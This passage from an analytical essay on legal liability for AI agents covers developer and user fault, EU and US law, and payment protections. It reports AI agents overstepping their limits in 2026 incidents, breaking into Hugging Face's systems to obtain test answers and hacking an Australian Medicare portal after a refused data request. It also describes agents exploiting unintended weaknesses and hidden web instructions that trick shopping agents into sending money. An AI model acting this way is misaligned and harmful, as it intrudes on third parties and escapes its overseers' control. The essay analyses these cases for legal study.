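Developer liability has drawbacks too. A developer that had to cover every loss would charge each customer about $2,000 more, so someone who translates menus would subsidize someone who translates merger agreements. Dana would also have less reason to take steps that only she can take easily, such as telling the agent to refuse legal documents. It seems better to make the developer liable for defects in the agent and the user liable for the choice of jobs, though many errors will involve both.

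### Break-ins that nobody ordered

Under a fault rule, liability depends on what a careful person would have foreseen. Two incidents in 2026 are the best evidence so far of what developers could foresee. OpenAI built and ran the agents in both, so there was no separate user to share the blame. Neither involved a purchase, but in both, the agents intruded on people who had never agreed to deal with them.

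Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, announced on July 16 that AI agents had broken into its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes more than 17,000 recorded actions. The company did not know which model the agents ran on. It closed the security holes, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials, hired forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents had run on its models. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability with some safeguards deliberately switched off, and the agents had broken in to get the answers to the test.

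OpenAI had received warnings before the intrusion into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board and that agents were reaching the internet without permission. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed its security tests, but the people in charge of the repair did not know what the earlier observations meant. The intrusion followed within days.

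The blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* points to an earlier warning. In May, 16 researchers, some of them from OpenAI, published a paper on the same security test. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had solved 210 of its problems, but 90 of those solutions did not count because the model had exploited a different weakness from the assigned one. This warning is milder, since finding another flaw in the target is far less serious than attacking another company. The observations in late May are much stronger evidence. OpenAI could not easily excuse itself by showing that the right people never heard about them, because courts generally treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in their work.

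OpenAI answered for the break-in mostly by cooperating. It identified itself, helped with the investigation and gave Hugging Face access to its models for defensive work. It did not mention compensation in its July statement. On August 3 the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI that it had been "on notice of the risks" and might have violated consumer-protection and privacy laws. They told it to preserve its records and stop such tests until it could show that it could run them safely. Rep. Casar's office later complained that OpenAI had not described or counted the earlier events in May and June, or named any government agency it had informed.

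American computer-crime law may not cover a case like this. The law firm Mishcon de Reya thinks the conduct would probably fall under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if a human had done it, but no individual directed these agents. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, raise the same question about Anthropic, whose models got into three organizations' systems during security tests. The Act targets intentional access. It lets victims sue, but not over the negligent design of software. Mishcon de Reya asks whether lawmakers should make it an offense to release a dangerous system negligently or recklessly.

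The second incident began with a much more ordinary task, researching medical spending. On June 19, Australian time, an OpenAI agent failed to get unpublished data from one government agency and then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026) reports that the portal held aggregate figures and that the government found the agent had seen no personal information.

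OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12 but did not tell Australia until September 10, when it emailed an address meant for tips from the public. The agency that runs Medicare noticed the email a day later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. On October 6 OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized to a parliamentary inquiry, as Pearlman (2026) recounts in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. He said OpenAI had wanted to establish the facts before telling anyone, and promised to notify victims immediately in future. The prime minister said investigators would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, and the government plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

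The Medicare breach will probably matter more for users like Dana. Developers expect trouble when they test an agent's hacking skills, but this agent was doing research. A developer who released a research or shopping agent today would struggle to call a similar break-in unforeseeable. Similarly, Frankfurt Kurnit says that oversight that courts accept now may count as negligent once better practices become common.

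In both cases the victims learned who was responsible because OpenAI told them. Kwon agreed that the Australian breach might never have come to light without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organizations of incidents involving its agents. A small operator with no reputation to protect might have kept quiet, and heavier liability would give it another reason to do so. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting. Such a rule would help only if the penalty for failing to report were worse than the liability that reporting would bring.

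### How far ordinary liability law stretches

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, disagrees with the many scholars who conclude from cases like these that AI needs its own liability rules. Herbosch compares the rules that would leave society best off with existing law on negligence and defective products, and finds that most AI resembles traditional products. The special difficulties arise with highly complex systems and with systems whose benefits go largely to people who don't pay for them. If a developer had to pay for all the harm such a system did but earned little from the good, it might not build the system.

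Herbosch also distinguishes people who choose to rely on an AI agent from people exposed to one without a choice, such as a patient who doesn't know that the hospital uses it. Dana chose her agent, while Hugging Face did not choose OpenAI's. The client is in between, since it chose the translation service but may have thought a human ran it.

One of Herbosch's refinements is to count inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. Under American product law, a manufacturer is liable for a manufacturing defect, such as a crack in a bottle, no matter how careful it was, while someone who claims a design defect often has to show that a reasonable alternative existed. Under this rule, if Dana's agent mistranslated the contract because its developer had trained it on faulty legal translations, a claimant would not have to prove that the developer had been careless.

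Proving what caused an error is also hard, because even well-tested agents make errors. Herbosch compares this to medical malpractice, where nobody can be sure the right treatment would have saved the patient. In Dana's example, of 1,000 customers whose developer skipped the tests, 20 would suffer an error in a year, and five of those would have suffered one anyway. Any given error therefore has a 75% chance of being due to the missing tests, which is enough for a court that requires only that the cause be more likely than not.

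If the tests would have cut the risk only from 2% to 1.2%, the chance that they would have prevented the loss would be 40%, and the claim would fail. Some American courts avoid that result in malpractice cases by awarding a share of the damages that matches the lost chance, which here would be 40% of $300,000, or $120,000. Courts could apply the same method to AI agents without any new theory, as long as they had reliable error rates. The developer has those figures, if anyone does, so courts would have to hold the developer responsible for any that it could easily have collected but didn't, as Kolt proposes.

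Users also have duties under ordinary law, including the principal's duty to choose and supervise an agent with care. Dana's use of a general-purpose agent for legal work would raise the question of whether she chose carelessly. Gabison and Xian would be more inclined to treat her agent's choice of an unknown translator as a question of supervision.

Herbosch's case for continuity seems persuasive for errors like a bad translation but is less convincing for the break-ins. The 2025 article covers AI built for specific tasks and treats general, humanlike AI as hypothetical, while the agent that hacked the Medicare portal had gone far beyond the task it was given. The larger obstacle for Dana's client, which is much older than AI, is that the loss is purely financial, so even a proven defect in the agent would probably not let the client recover from the agent's developer.

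### Europe's two directives

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, goes further than American law by expressly counting software, including AI, as a product. A person injured by a defective AI system can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving carelessness, and also from the maker of a defective component, which could be the firm that supplied the model. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court may presume one when the evidence makes it likely. Terms of service can't exclude this liability. Free, open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it in the course of a business.

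But the directive compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, excluding property and data used purely for work. A consumer could have a claim against the manufacturer if an agent deleted the family photographs, but not if it spent €5,000 on the wrong sofa. A company misled by a faulty translation would have no claim either. Most losses from buying and selling through AI agents are financial, so the directive does not cover them.

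The proposed AI Liability Directive might have helped with some of these losses. It dealt with fault-based claims under national law, which in France, for example, can cover purely financial harm. If a victim had shown that a provider or user breached a duty of care, courts would have presumed that the breach led to the AI's output where that was reasonably likely, and the defendant could have tried to disprove it. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission withdrew the proposal, so victims still have to rely on national rules of proof, which differ from country to country.

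### Payments the agent was allowed to make

When a thief uses a stolen bank card, American law puts most of the loss on the bank, which can run fraud checks and spread the cost over millions of customers. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits a consumer's loss to $50 if the consumer reports the theft within two business days of discovering it, and usually to $500 after that. A consumer who leaves a fraudulent transfer on a bank statement unreported for more than 60 days can lose more. The limit for credit cards is $50.

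Payment protections cover only unauthorized transfers, which is a problem when an AI agent does the buying. Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, a transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave the card or password. Suppose a shopper's agent books a $900 hotel room when the shopper expected to spend $250. The bank owes the shopper nothing whether a court treats the agent as a tool, in which case the shopper made the payment, or as a separate actor, in which case the shopper gave it the password.

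The result is less certain if someone tricked the agent. A fraudster can hide text in a web page that tells visiting agents to send $500 to the fraudster's account. The shopper could argue that the fraudster started the transfer and that the shopper never gave the fraudster any password. The bank would reply that the shopper's own agent sent the money. In 2021 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau explained that a transfer is unauthorized when a fraudster tricks a customer into revealing login details and then uses them. But customers generally have no protection if a fraudster persuades them to send the money themselves. A court could compare a deceived agent to either kind of customer.

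Davis Wright Tremaine concludes that the existing rules on unauthorized transactions do not fit neatly with agents that act on their own, and the Senate's agent-registration bill, S. 5051, does not solve this problem. Britain's refund rules offer one model. Since October 2024, British payment companies have had to refund most consumers whom fraudsters trick into sending money by bank transfer, up to £85,000, with the sender's and recipient's companies each paying half. The recipient's company has to contribute because it opened the fraudster's account and can monitor it.

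A similar rule would work better for losses caused by hidden instructions than for those caused by ordinary errors. A bank may be able to spot a suspicious recipient, but it can't tell that a hotel room costs more than the shopper wanted. The agent's developer could more easily prevent that mistake, for instance by having the agent ask the shopper to confirm any price above a limit.

None of these protections would help Dana. The American Act covers only accounts used for personal or household purposes, and her agent trades for a business. If an agent pays in stablecoins from its own wallet, there may be no bank to complain to.

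### Liability for developers, duties for software

The draft SAFE AI Act, which Congress has not passed, would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect after 18 months. California's AB 316 only stops defendants from using the AI's autonomy as a defense, whereas this draft would let victims claim against the developer.

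Such a rule fits the break-ins well, because OpenAI could have prevented the attack, while Hugging Face could not have negotiated with OpenAI beforehand or inspected its tests. It is less clear whether the rule would help Dana's client. A mistranslation is unintended, and the client is a stranger to the developer, but a court might not consider a bad translation an action "against" the client. If it did, the developer would be liable even for errors that Dana could have prevented more cheaply, unless the final text let the developer recover a share from her. The rule would also be hard on firms that give their models away, because they have no customers to charge for the cost.

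Cullen O'Keefe and his co-authors would put legal duties on AI agents without necessarily making them legal persons. According to The Regulatory Review's summary of their *Fordham Law Review* article, they also say developers should build "Law-Following AIs" for high-stakes work. These agents would refuse to break the law even when breaking it would serve the user's goal. They think future agents could find the relevant law, keep up with changes and ask for help in difficult cases, so developers would not have to turn every statute into code.

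The break-in at Hugging Face shows both the appeal of this idea and a difficulty with it. OpenAI's records show that an agent reasoned the attack was "arguably unauthorized," and the group went ahead anyway. The agent had recognized the legal problem, so teaching it more law might not have been enough. It also had to put obeying the law ahead of finishing the test, and developers do not yet know how to guarantee that.

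Giving software legal duties could still help decide who pays. An employer is vicariously liable only if the employee has done something wrong, and it is hard to say that a tool with no duties has done wrong. If the agent had its own legal duties, a court could find that it had breached one and make its operator or developer pay. But the duty would have to cover the harm that occurred. A Law-Following AI would probably have stayed out of the Medicare portal, yet it could still have made the $300,000 mistake while translating the client's contract in good faith, without breaking any rule against theft or fraud.
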